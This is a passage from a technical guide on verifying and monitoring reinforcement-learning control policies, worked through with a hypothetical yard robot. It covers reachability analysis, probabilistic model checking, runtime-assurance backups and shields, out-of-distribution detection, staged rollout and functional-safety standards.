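The simplest property to check is whether a small change in the input can change the action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. The analyst specifies a set of inputs, such as every sensor reading within the noise limits, and the unsafe actions. A verification tool then tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unsafe action, or to find one that does.

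Suppose the yard robot has an obstacle ahead at a measured distance of $d$ metres. It drives on if a tiny network gives a positive score, and otherwise stops. The score is

$$4\max(0,\,d-1)-\max(0,\,d)$$

The sensor reads 1.1 metres and can be wrong by 0.15 metres, so the network's input could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.25. Over that range, the first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0.95, so the score is at most 0.05. A positive score would make the robot drive on, so this limit does not prove that it stops. But the two extremes cannot occur at the same distance. If the analyst splits the range at 1.1 metres, the limit falls to −0.55 for the nearer half and −0.1 for the farther half, which proves that the robot stops for every input in this range.

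Modern verifiers compute tighter bounds than this, but many split the problem in the same way, a technique called branch and bound. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound. The yard robot might always stop for an obstacle ahead but still drift sideways into a fence, because the check does not cover where each action takes the robot. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checked compressed networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system in closed loop, with the network applied again at every step, and found a sequence of steps that led to an unsafe state.

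### How error bounds accumulate

Reachability analysis checks the closed loop by passing a whole set of states through the network and the equations of motion, then repeating this for the next step. The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so the tool uses a somewhat larger set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set. However, the excess from each step carries over into the next.

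Suppose the yard robot starts within 1 metre of the middle of a lane, with a fence 2 metres from the middle on each side. Let $x$ be the robot's offset from the middle. At each step, the policy moves it sideways by $u=-0.5x$, give or take 2 centimetres, so the offset roughly halves and the robot is never in danger of hitting a fence.

A crude tool stores only the range of each quantity. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −0.52 and 0.52, it computes a range of −1.52 to 1.52 for the next offset. This calculation leaves out the fact that the robot always steers back towards the middle.

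A Taylor model keeps most of that information. It describes each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval (the remainder) for everything the polynomial leaves out. With $z$ for the starting offset, the first step gives

$$x+u = z-0.5z+[-0.02,\,0.02] = 0.5z+[-0.02,\,0.02]$$

The polynomials combine correctly, but the remainders are still only ranges. If the remainder is $\pm r$ at one step, it is $\pm(1.5r+0.02)$ at the next. The table shows how far, in metres, the robot could be from the middle.

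| Step | True limit | Ranges only | Taylor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 7.86 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 39.9 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 59.9 | 2.27 |

The proof fails at the second step if it uses only ranges. With the Taylor model, the proof shows that the robot stays off the fence for nine steps. The result is inconclusive at the tenth step, even though the robot is by then within about 4 centimetres of the middle.

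Tools can slow this growth by splitting the starting set or calculating several steps together. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the forward calculation with a backward one.

### The underwater docking study

In a 2024 study, Dong and colleagues used reachability analysis to estimate the reliability of a BlueROV2 underwater vehicle that had learned to dock by steering itself into a cage in a water tank.

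The analysis starts from an observed position and adds an interval for sensor error. It represents this set of possible positions as a Taylor model and passes it through the network. Each layer first computes weighted sums, which Taylor models handle directly, and then applies a nonlinear activation function. The tool replaces this function with a polynomial and adds the largest possible approximation error to the Taylor model's remainder. It also moves the highest-order terms into the remainder to keep the polynomials short. The network outputs a range of possible actions, and the tool uses the equations of motion to compute the set of possible next positions. It repeats these steps along the whole trajectory. If any of these sets overlaps the cage structure, the starting set counts as unsafe.

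Dong and colleagues made an existing tool, POLAR, faster for networks that use the ReLU activation function. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it needs an approximation only when the input range includes zero. Skipping the unnecessary approximations cut the mean computing time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds in a test with 500 samples. It also tightened the bounds, because the exact cases add no error.

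To get from individual starting sets $C_i$ to an overall failure probability, they weighted each result by $G(C_i)$, the set's probability under the operational profile:

$$\hat p_F=\sum_i G(C_i)\,\big(1-\Pr(\text{safe from } C_i)\big)$$

Since the reachability check gives only a yes or a no, each set adds either its full weight or nothing.

They applied this to 500 initial states, and the estimate was more pessimistic than one from random sampling because of over-approximation. Suppose 1,000 equally likely sets cover all the yard robot's starting positions, and the tool proves 940 of them safe. Of the other 60, 40 are safe but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The remaining 20 contain dangerous positions, but only a tenth of the positions in each lead to a crash. The true failure probability is 20/1,000 × 0.1 = 0.2%, about what random trials would find. The reachability estimate is 60/1,000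 = 6%, a valid upper limit but 30 times too high. With the original version of POLAR, errors grew so quickly that almost every starting set in the docking study looked unsafe.

In the docking study, Dong and colleagues sampled starting positions because checking sets that covered every position would have taken too much computing power, so their overall estimate is not itself a proof. If all 500 had passed, the 95% upper bound on the probability of an unsafe starting set would have been 0.6%, the same as for 500 ordinary trials without a failure. Each pass would still be stronger evidence than a single trial, because it also covers the surrounding positions and sensor errors.

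### Why the dynamics model matters

Reachability analysis requires a full model of the dynamics, whereas random trials require only a system to run. The analysis tool has to bound the next state for every combination of state and action in a set, and a simulator run gives the next state for only one such combination. Dong and colleagues list this need for complete information as a limitation of their method.

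An analyst can allow for an imperfect model by assuming larger disturbances, but this weakens the proof. In the lane example, allowing 5 centimetres of unexplained sideways movement instead of 2 shortens the period the proof covers from nine steps to seven.

Modelling choices can reverse a verification result. In the annual comparison of closed-loop verification tools described in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), three tools proved that a neural network controlling a pendulum meets its requirement when it updates its output 20 times a second. A fourth tool, which modelled the network as reacting continuously, found that the same network fails. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, also found that the requirement does not hold when the pendulum's motion is calculated in steps of 0.05 seconds.

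Assumptions about people matter in the same way. One benchmark in the comparison is a version of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. Three tools proved it safe for two of four initial rates of descent, assuming that the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, it is safe for only one of the four.

### Probabilistic model checking

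Reachability analysis treats every disturbance within the assumed limits as possible, however unlikely. If a forklift swerves into the robot's path once in 10,000 crossings, the check fails, even if the requirement allows one crash in 1,000 crossings. Probabilistic model checking takes these probabilities into account.

The analyst first describes the system as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, often in the modelling language of the PRISM tool. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action in each state and turns the process into a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes how one tool builds this chain, starting from the initial state. The tool runs the policy network in each state it reaches to get the action, then adds only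 the states that can follow.

The analyst then writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example,

$$P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg\,\text{collision}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{goal})$$

requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot avoids collisions until it reaches the goal. The symbol $\Diamond$ means "eventually". A model checker such as PRISM or Storm computes the probability from the chain and compares it with the limit.

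A three-state chain is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the yard robot is "clear" when nothing is within a metre of it, "close" when something is, and "crashed" after a collision. The table gives the probability of each state one second later.

| From | Clear | Close | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Close | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Crashed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A crossing starts in the clear state and takes 60 seconds. The requirement is at most one crash in 1,000 crossings, or $P_{\le 0.001}(\Diamond^{\le 60}\,\text{crashed})$. Let $a_k$ be the probability of a crash within $k$ seconds from the clear state, and $b_k$ the same probability from the close state. Then

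$$a_{k+1}=0.98\,a_k+0.02\,b_k, \qquad b_{k+1}=0.9\,a_k+0.099\,b_k+0.001$$

Both $a$ and $b$ start at zero. After one second, $a_1=0$ and $b_1=0.001$. After two, $a_2=0.00002$ and $b_2=0.0011$, and after three, $a_3$ is about 0.00004. After 60 seconds, $a_{60}$ is 0.00128, or about one crash in 780 crossings, so the robot does not meet the requirement. Without the 60-second limit, the crash probability would be 1, because in this model a robot that drives forever is certain to crash.

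The calculation involves no sampling, so assessing very rare failures doesn't require millions of runs. It can also reveal faults that a score on individual decisions would miss. Gross used it to check small networks whose weights a language model had written directly. In one case, a round of corrections raised the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but caused it to violate a safety requirement about fuel reserves. The model checker detected the violation, and another round of corrections fixed it. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same workflow to language models that choose the actions themselves.

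The main obstacle is the number of states. If the yard is a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the positions of the robot and three forklifts alone give 10,000⁴ = 10¹⁶ combinations. Analysts therefore merge many situations into a few abstract states, as in the three-state chain. An abstract model can also restrict what an agent may do, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, 2018) proposes.

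### What is lost when the chain comes from the agent's own runs

The probabilities in an abstract chain are often estimated from test runs. Dong and colleagues studied a small wheeled robot and grouped its situations into states by distance to the nearest obstacle, with a separate state for a crash. They counted the transitions between these states in recorded runs and used the observed proportions as probabilities. They checked that the results stabilized as they added runs, and used 300 runs for their main experiments, but did not calculate confidence intervals.

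The model checker's result is exact for the estimated chain, but the chain can be wrong. In the yard example, 300 crossings would include about 384 seconds in the close state. With a crash probability of 0.001 per second, there is a 68% chance that none of the crossings ends in a crash. The estimated probability of moving from close to crashed would then be zero, so the model checker would compute a crash probability of zero.

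A better approach is to give each transition a range of probabilities and compute the worst case. Storm supports such models, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. With no crash in 384 seconds in the close state, the 95% upper bound on the crash probability in that state is about 0.8% per second, which gives about 1% per crossing. But 300 crossings without a crash give the same 1% bound directly from the count, so the chain adds no evidence about the crash rate here.

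The chain becomes more useful when some of the evidence comes from other sources. If separate tests cover 3,000 seconds in the close state without a crash, the bound per second falls to 0.1% and the bound per crossing to about 0.13%. This assumes that the tests represent the close situations in real crossings and that the estimate of how often these situations occur is accurate.

Merging situations also discards their history, so the Markov assumption may no longer hold. For example, a robot that has been close to a fence for ten seconds is probably stuck. Suppose 1 in 90 visits to the close state lasts 11 seconds and all the others last one second. The robot then stays close from one second to the next about 10% of the time. In a Markov chain with that probability, only 1 in 10 billion visits would last at least 11 seconds. The chain could therefore badly underestimate the probability of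 exceeding a time limit in an unsafe zone, even if its overall crash probability were correct.

### The size of system that tools can verify

The 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues illustrates the current limits of closed-loop verification. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, five of which appear in the table. The report describes the navigation and docking controllers as trained by reinforcement learning.

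| Task | Hidden layers | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 3 of 64 neurons | 12 | 50 | Proved by two tools, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Simple car reaching a target | 1 of 500 neurons | 4 | 50 | Proved by three tools, in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Robot navigating around an obstacle | 2 of 64 neurons | 4 | 30 | Proved by two tools, in about 2 and 7 minutes |
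| Cart balancing a pole | Not stated | 4 | 500 | Proved by one tool, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft keeping to a speed limit while docking | 2 of 256 neurons | 4 | 40 | Not proved for the full starting set |

No network in the comparison had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one had become much faster on several of them.

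A proof for a smaller starting set can cover very little of the original problem. For the cart, the tool reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. A third tool proved the quadrotor's requirement only after making six starting ranges 100 times narrower, which leaves one trillionth of the original volume.

Training can make a policy easier to verify. The navigation controller in the table was trained in the standard way, and the slower of the two tools took 7 minutes to verify it. The same tool took about 2 seconds to verify a second controller, which was trained on whole sets of uncertain states.

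Akinwande and colleagues report a newer method that, with time divided into steps, completed the analysis for 10 of 12 problems from the 2025 comparison. It proved the requirement for six and computed the reachable sets for the other four, where the requirement does not hold. The quadrotor and docking spacecraft problems remained unsolved.

Policies that use camera images are harder still to verify, because the proof requires a model of what the camera will see. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a small network to generate images from the system's state and physical conditions such as lighting. On an emergency-braking task with colour images, their procedure either proved safety or found a failure in over 80% of the state space. On a greyscale version with an existing image model, it did so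 for the entire state space, where an earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. These results apply to a real camera only to the extent that the image model accurately reproduces what the camera would see.

A full proof for the yard robot is therefore infeasible. A crossing takes 600 control steps, a realistic laser scanner or camera supplies far more than 12 inputs, and nobody has reliable equations for how forklift drivers behave. Language-model agents are even harder to verify because they have billions of parameters and their users can type anything. An assessor could more realistically try to prove a property of single decisions, such as never driving towards an obstacle less than a metre away, or verify a small braking controller that uses only distance and speed.

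## Safeguards and monitoring after deployment

When a policy is too large to verify, a braking controller that uses only distance and speed can guard against its errors by taking over whenever the policy brings the robot too close to something. This arrangement is called runtime assurance. The operator also needs a way to notice when conditions have changed since the trials, and a rule for what to do when the policy changes.

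### Handing control to a trusted backup

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A runtime assurance system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case, but the same design works with a learned policy.

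The best-known version is the Simplex architecture from the 1990s. A learned controller proposes each action, and a monitor checks the system's state. If the state is too close to danger, as defined by a switching rule, a simple, verified backup controller acts instead.

The switching rule depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an unrecoverable state in which a car is two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't crashed yet, but it can't stop in time.

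Suppose the yard robot drives at 2.5 metres a second and must stop at least half a metre from any obstacle. On a dry surface, its brakes slow it by 2.5 m/s². Up to 0.3 seconds pass between a sensor reading and the start of braking, including the wait for the monitor's next check. With $v$ for speed, $t_d$ for the delay and $a$ for the braking rate, the robot can still stop in time for a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ if

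$$d \ge 0.5 + v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.5 + 0.75 + 1.25 = 2.5 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor checks the distance ten times a second and applies the brakes when it falls below the limit. When the robot moves at 1 metre a second, the limit is only 1 metre. If a forklift is approaching at 2 metres a second, it covers another 2.6 metres while the robot stops, so the limit at full speed rises to 5.1 metres.

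Handing control back to the policy requires a separate rule. A stopped robot satisfies the formula at any distance above half a metre, so the monitor would release the brakes at once and the policy might drive at the obstacle again. To prevent this rapid switching, known as chattering, the monitor could wait until nothing is within 4 metres. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional design, and the paper adds a rule for returning it.

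ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets requirements for this design, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data for consistency before the monitor uses them. It also distinguishes the bound that the system must never cross (half a metre in the yard) from the threshold at which the monitor acts (2.5 metres). Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, regardless of what the learned controller did.

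In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind that edition. For every condition in which the learned controller will operate, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation in that condition. The monitor and backup must also meet the same assurance level as the function they protect, which is feasible because they are much simpler than the learned controller.

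Some useful backup controllers are hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. The system accepts a learned action only if the backup controller has a plan from the resulting state that passes a safety check. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed.

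### Removing unsafe actions in advance

A shield removes unsafe actions before the policy can take them. One way to build it is to calculate, for each action, the lowest crash probability that is still achievable afterwards:

$$q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}q(s',a')$$

The value is 1 once the robot has crashed and 0 once it has arrived. In the forklift lane example, going while the lane is busy has a value of 0.05, and waiting has a value of 0 because the robot can wait until the lane is clear. A shield with a limit of 0.01 therefore blocks "go" whenever the lane is busy. The "always go" policy then behaves like "wait for clear", and its crash rate falls from 1% to zero.

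But the shield relies on a sensor to detect whether the lane is busy. Suppose the sensor reports a busy lane as clear 10% of the time, independently at each step. A robot that waits several steps gives the sensor several chances to be wrong, so it enters a busy lane in 25% of the crossings that start with a busy lane. The crash rate is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.25%, a quarter of the original rate, even though the sensor identifies a busy lane correctly 90% of the time.

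The limit also applies to each action separately. If a shield allowed a 0.1% risk at each of 600 steps, the risk over a whole crossing could reach 45%.

Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often use "shield" for a safeguard that also operates during training. Such a shield prevents crashes while the agent learns, but the agent may come to depend on it, so the assessor should treat the agent and shield as one system.

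When a network replaces a finite table of decisions, developers can check it against every entry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this for two simplified aircraft collision avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Their best designs reproduce at least 97% of the entries, and a small lookup table overrides the network for the rest. The guarantee covers only the grid points in the original table, while real aircraft also fly between them. It also ensures only that the system agrees with that table, so someone still has to show that the table's advice is safe.

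### How the protection can fail

With runtime assurance and shielding, the case for safety depends on the monitor, the backup and the model that connects them, rather than on the policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions hold. A system that works as designed can still cause an accident if one of those assumptions is wrong.

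A slightly longer delay before braking can eliminate the robot's safety margin. If the delay is 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, the robot travels another half metre and stops just as it touches the obstacle.

A wrong model can do more damage. If rain halves the braking rate, the robot needs 3.75 metres to stop with the required clearance. A monitor that still uses 2.5 metres lets it hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres a second. The designer can always assume a wet surface, but the backup will then intervene more often on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that safe switching is limited by how well designers can describe the states from which the backup can recover.

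The policy may also reach states that the backup cannot handle. For example, braking in the forklift lane endangers the robot if a forklift is close behind. Either the monitor has to act before the robot enters the lane, or the robot needs a backup that can drive it out of the lane.

Finally, the monitor and the policy can fail together, as when low sun blinded both sensors in the earlier example. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant copies of a component can all fail from the same design fault, which is a reason to use a different algorithm or type of sensor for the backup.

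### Recognising unfamiliar situations

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when a situation differs from those in training, so that a backup can take over. It can flag that a robot is carrying an unusual load or receiving faulty data, which a distance rule does not detect.

Checking an agent's observations one at a time may not be enough to detect a fault. Suppose the yard robot's camera images start arriving half a second late. Each image shows an ordinary view of the yard, but the view no longer changes when it should in response to the robot's wheel commands.

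*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares 15 detectors, including on faults such as delayed observations. The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step receives a higher alarm score than a normal one. With delayed observations in a simulated lunar lander, a standard detector that examined single states scored 0.50, no better than chance. One that predicted the next state from the current state and action scored 0.69, which is better but still weak.

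Mittag and colleagues' detector learns from normal runs how the state usually changes after each action. In use, it measures how unlikely the latest change is, compares the result with the normal value for that moment in the episode, and averages over the last 20 steps. On six simulated tasks and four kinds of fault, it reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, the strongest earlier method. They recommend a simpler version, which only predicts forward in time and did at least as well on most measures.

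They also found a flaw in a common way of testing detectors. Alarm scores often drift during a normal episode, so comparing scores before and after a fault can make drift look like detection. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault in episodes that had none. The researchers therefore compared each faulty episode with a normal one at the same time step.

Detecting a change is useful only if the alarm comes early enough to prevent harm. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can you trust your Agent?* with a simulated robot arm that moved a box to a target and succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They ran 100 episodes with each of five changes that were absent from training, such as a heavier box or one that was already moving. They counted dropping the box onto the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres, as a safety-critical event.

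The three detectors did well by the usual measure, with average AUROCs of about 0.90. Haider and colleagues then replayed each dangerous episode, stopping the arm earlier and earlier until this prevented the drop, to find the latest moment at which an alarm would have been useful. By that standard, the detectors caught only 52% to 65% of the dangerous cases on average, with false-positive rates of 81% to 85%. They mostly detected that something had changed, whether or not it was dangerous.

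The backup was also inadequate for some of the changes. Stopping the arm early enough could have prevented all 30 drops of the heavy box, but only 27 of the 68 drops when the box was already moving. Across all five changes, a perfect detector could have prevented only 151 of the 198 drops.

Detection improved in the 2026 results, but Mittag and colleagues did not test whether a backup could have acted in time. Their detector took about 11 steps on average to raise an alarm. At ten steps a second, the yard robot would travel 2.75 metres in that time, more than the distance at which its brakes must take over.

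A monitor can also predict danger directly. Zolfagharian describes one called SMARLA, which estimates the chance of a safety violation from the values the agent assigns to its possible actions. This avoids alarms about situations that are new but harmless, but it may miss dangers that did not occur in its training data.

### False alarms when danger is rare

Mittag and colleagues set their alarm thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps would raise an alarm. That means about 30 false alarms in a 600-step crossing, so the robot could not stop for each one.

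Suppose a stricter detector raises a false alarm in 1% of normal crossings and catches 90% of dangerous ones in time. The robot makes 50,000 crossings a year, and one in 10,000 is dangerous.

| | Crossings a year | Crossings with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 5 | 4.5 |
| Normal | 49,995 | 500 |

The operator gets about two false alarms every working day and a real one about every 11 weeks, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise false alarms in no more than about one in 11,000 normal crossings, or once in 6.7 million steps.

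Whether 500 false alarms a year are acceptable depends on the response. If each one stops the robot for two minutes, the site loses about 17 hours a year, which may be acceptable. But if each one calls a person to the yard, that person may soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A practical compromise is to slow the robot after an unfamiliarity alarm and reserve emergency braking for the distance rule. Slowing to 1 metre a second cuts the robot's stopping distance by more than half.

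### Introducing the policy in stages

Before a new policy controls the robot, the operator can run it in shadow mode, like the AI Clinician. The policy receives live sensor data and proposes actions, but the old controller still controls the robot. This shows how the new policy behaves with real sensors and how often the monitor would have overruled it. Shadow mode has the same weakness as a held-out test set, because the robot visits only the states that the old controller reaches.

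A limited release tests the policy in the states that its own actions lead to. The site might start with one robot, in daylight and dry weather, at 1 metre a second, with a supervisor holding a stop button. About 3,000 crossings without a dangerous situation would support a limit of one in 1,000 under those conditions. A crossing has to count as a failure if the supervisor stops the robot to prevent danger, because otherwise the record would reflect the safety of the robot and supervisor together.

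The operator can then compare the old and new controllers in a randomised trial. Assigning whole days at random is better than assigning single crossings, since forklift drivers who have just met a cautious robot may behave differently towards the next one. Suppose the old controller needs emergency braking in 2% of crossings and the new one in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the operator needs about 2,300 crossings with each controller, or 23 working days in total at 200 crossings a day. The trial needs more days if crossings on the same day tend to have similar outcomes.

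The trial has to rely on warning signs such as emergency braking because collisions are so rare. If the new controller halved the collision rate from one in 500,000 crossings to one in a million, detecting the improvement would take about 47 million crossings, or 940 years, by the same calculation. But less emergency braking is evidence of greater safety only if braking events and collisions have the same causes.

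In an early field comparison, reported by Bellemare and colleagues in 2020, a learned controller kept stratospheric balloons nearer their assigned positions than the controller that the balloon company Loon had used before. The controlled experiment ran for 39 days over the Pacific Ocean. It provided good evidence of performance, but 39 days is too short to learn much about rare failures.

### Which evidence survives retraining

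F3269 is meant to let developers upgrade the learned function after certification with little new approval work. This is justified if engineers have proved that the backup can recover from every state at the switching threshold, whatever the policy commands, because the proof still holds after retraining. If they have only measured the backup's coverage, the figure applies only to the old policy, as the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues showed.

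| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirement | Still useful, but check for new kinds of behaviour |
| Operational profile | Valid until the site changes or people adapt |
| Worst-case proof for the monitor and backup | Valid if the hardware, surroundings and threshold are unchanged |
| Measured coverage of the backup | Measure again |
| Trials without failures | Direct evidence only for the old policy |
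| Simulator validation | Valid where the new policy visits similar states |
| Known failures from directed searches | Rerun them, then search again |

Shadow running can reduce the amount of new testing. Suppose both policies always choose the same action in the same state. Until they first disagree, they follow the same path, so a shadow run shows how often a crossing would contain a disagreement. Let $\rho$ be that share of crossings and $q$ the probability that the new policy fails in one of them. Then

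$$p_F(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le p_F(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \rho\,q$$

If the old and new policies disagree in 2% of crossings and the new one fails in at most one in 200 of those, retraining adds at most one failure in 10,000 crossings. Showing this takes about 600 runs without a failure, if the assessor can recreate a representative sample of the disagreements. Testing the new policy from scratch would take 30,000 crossings. With continuous actions, the policies almost always differ slightly, so the assessor also has to show that small differences are harmless.

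### Keeping online learning within limits

A policy that learns continuously can change faster than anyone can test it. The simplest safeguard is to let a copy learn while a frozen version controls the robot, and to release the copy only after it passes fixed tests. The operator should also limit the total change since the last full assessment, because ten updates that each affect 2% of crossings could together affect 20%.

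The monitor and backup should stay outside the learning process. Phan and colleagues retrain a neural controller during operation to correct unsafe behaviour, while a backup protects the system. Their case studies include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. An assessor should check that the backup takes over less often over time, since a policy that is not penalised for takeovers may learn to rely on it.

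In clinical trials that use online learning, a fault can both harm participants and spoil the data. Trella and colleagues use the term "algorithm fidelity" for the ability to avoid both problems in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). They draw on Oralytics, a trial in which an algorithm learned when to send people prompts about brushing their teeth. The researchers planned for likely faults before the trial and built an automatic system to monitor for them while it ran.

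*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports on a second trial, MiWaves, and recommends ranking possible faults by severity and deciding in advance how the system will respond to each. Most of the faults that occurred were ordinary software problems, such as database timeouts and lost connections. Fallback procedures kept treatment going and kept incorrect data out of the analysis. The same approach suits the yard robot, which should keep running the last approved version if an update fails.

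### A minimal monitoring plan

The plan below assumes 1,000 crossings a week, with the backup taking over in about ten of them. Most of these takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. A takeover is necessary if the policy had created a dangerous situation, and the limit for necessary takeovers is one in 10,000 crossings.

| What to monitor | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and breaches of the half-metre bound | One | Withdraw the policy and investigate the monitor and backup |
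| Necessary takeovers | Four in three months | Withdraw the policy and repeat the assessment |
| All takeovers | 20 in a week | Reduce speed and review the recordings |
| Daily brake test | Braking rate or delay worse than the model assumes | Stop the robot until it is repaired or the threshold is corrected |
| Weather, light and traffic | A condition outside the operational design domain | Stop the robot |
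| Operational profile | Shares of conditions differ clearly from those assumed | Recalculate the failure probability |
| Policy, sensors or software | Any unapproved change | Restore the last approved version |

Withdrawing the policy means returning to the old controller or to manual driving, so the site has to keep one of these ready.

The takeover triggers balance false alarms against delayed detection. If takeovers occur independently at the usual rate, 20 or more will occur in a week by chance about once every five or six years. If the rate doubles, the trigger has a 53% chance of detecting the change in the first week and a 78% chance within two weeks.

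The trigger for necessary takeovers is slower. A policy at its limit has about a 4% chance of having four or more necessary takeovers in three months. If its rate rises to five times the limit, the chance is 87%, but the robot may run for weeks before the fourth takeover. The operator should therefore investigate each necessary takeover when it happens.

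## What the safety standards ask for and which techniques carry over

The people who approve the yard robot, such as a customer's safety engineer or an insurer, will normally want it judged against published standards. Most of these are written for software that engineers programmed from a specification of what it should do in each situation. A policy that learns by trial and error has no such specification, so several of the usual techniques need changes and a few produce no useful evidence.

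| Document | Purpose | Reinforcement learning | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry | No specific provision | Second edition, 2010 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI and functional safety | AI in general | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | AI in general | Draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics | No specific provision | Second edition, 2018 |
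| ISO 21448 | Vehicle hazards that arise without a fault | No specific provision | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | AI in general, with much on data sets | Published 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for driverless vehicles | Any technique | First published 2020 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI | Any technique, with a clause on continued learning | In force, with phased application |
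| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed aviation rules for AI | Left for later | Awaiting replies to comments in September 2026 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Aviation guidance ahead of rules | Included | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Process for developing machine learning in aviation | Built around data sets | Planned for the end of 2026 |

### General functional safety

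IEC 61508, on which many industries base their own standards, covers safety functions, which put or keep a system in a safe state, as the robot's emergency brake does. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. If the system needs the function at most once a year, the level limits the probability that the function fails when needed, from less than 1 in 10 at SIL 1 to less than 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. If the system needs the function more often, the level limits its dangerous failures per hour.

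A policy can affect which limit applies even though it is not part of the safety function. If the robot makes 50,000 crossings a year and a dangerous situation arises in one of every 10,000, it needs its brake five times a year, so the hourly limit applies. If retraining reduces that rate to one in 60,000, the robot needs the brake less than once a year, so the other limit applies, although the brake itself has not changed.

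The standard also exempts an ordinary control system from its requirements, provided that nobody claims it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. The yard policy needs no such claim, because a crossing takes a minute and one dangerous situation in 10,000 crossings is therefore one in 167 hours of driving. The site still needs evidence for the figure of one in 10,000, because the requirement for the brake depends on it. The agents at Aramco's Fadhili plant, which rely on the plant's existing safety functions, also seem to fit this exemption.

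ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies this thinking to AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I, they can cover Class II only with extra measures, and no known measures are enough for Class III. The report also grades the AI's role, from taking part in a safety function (level A) to having no effect on one (level D). The yard policy with a verified brake fits level C, which is for AI that affects a safety function only indirectly. If the policy had to avoid collisions by itself, it would be at level A, and probably in Class II at best.

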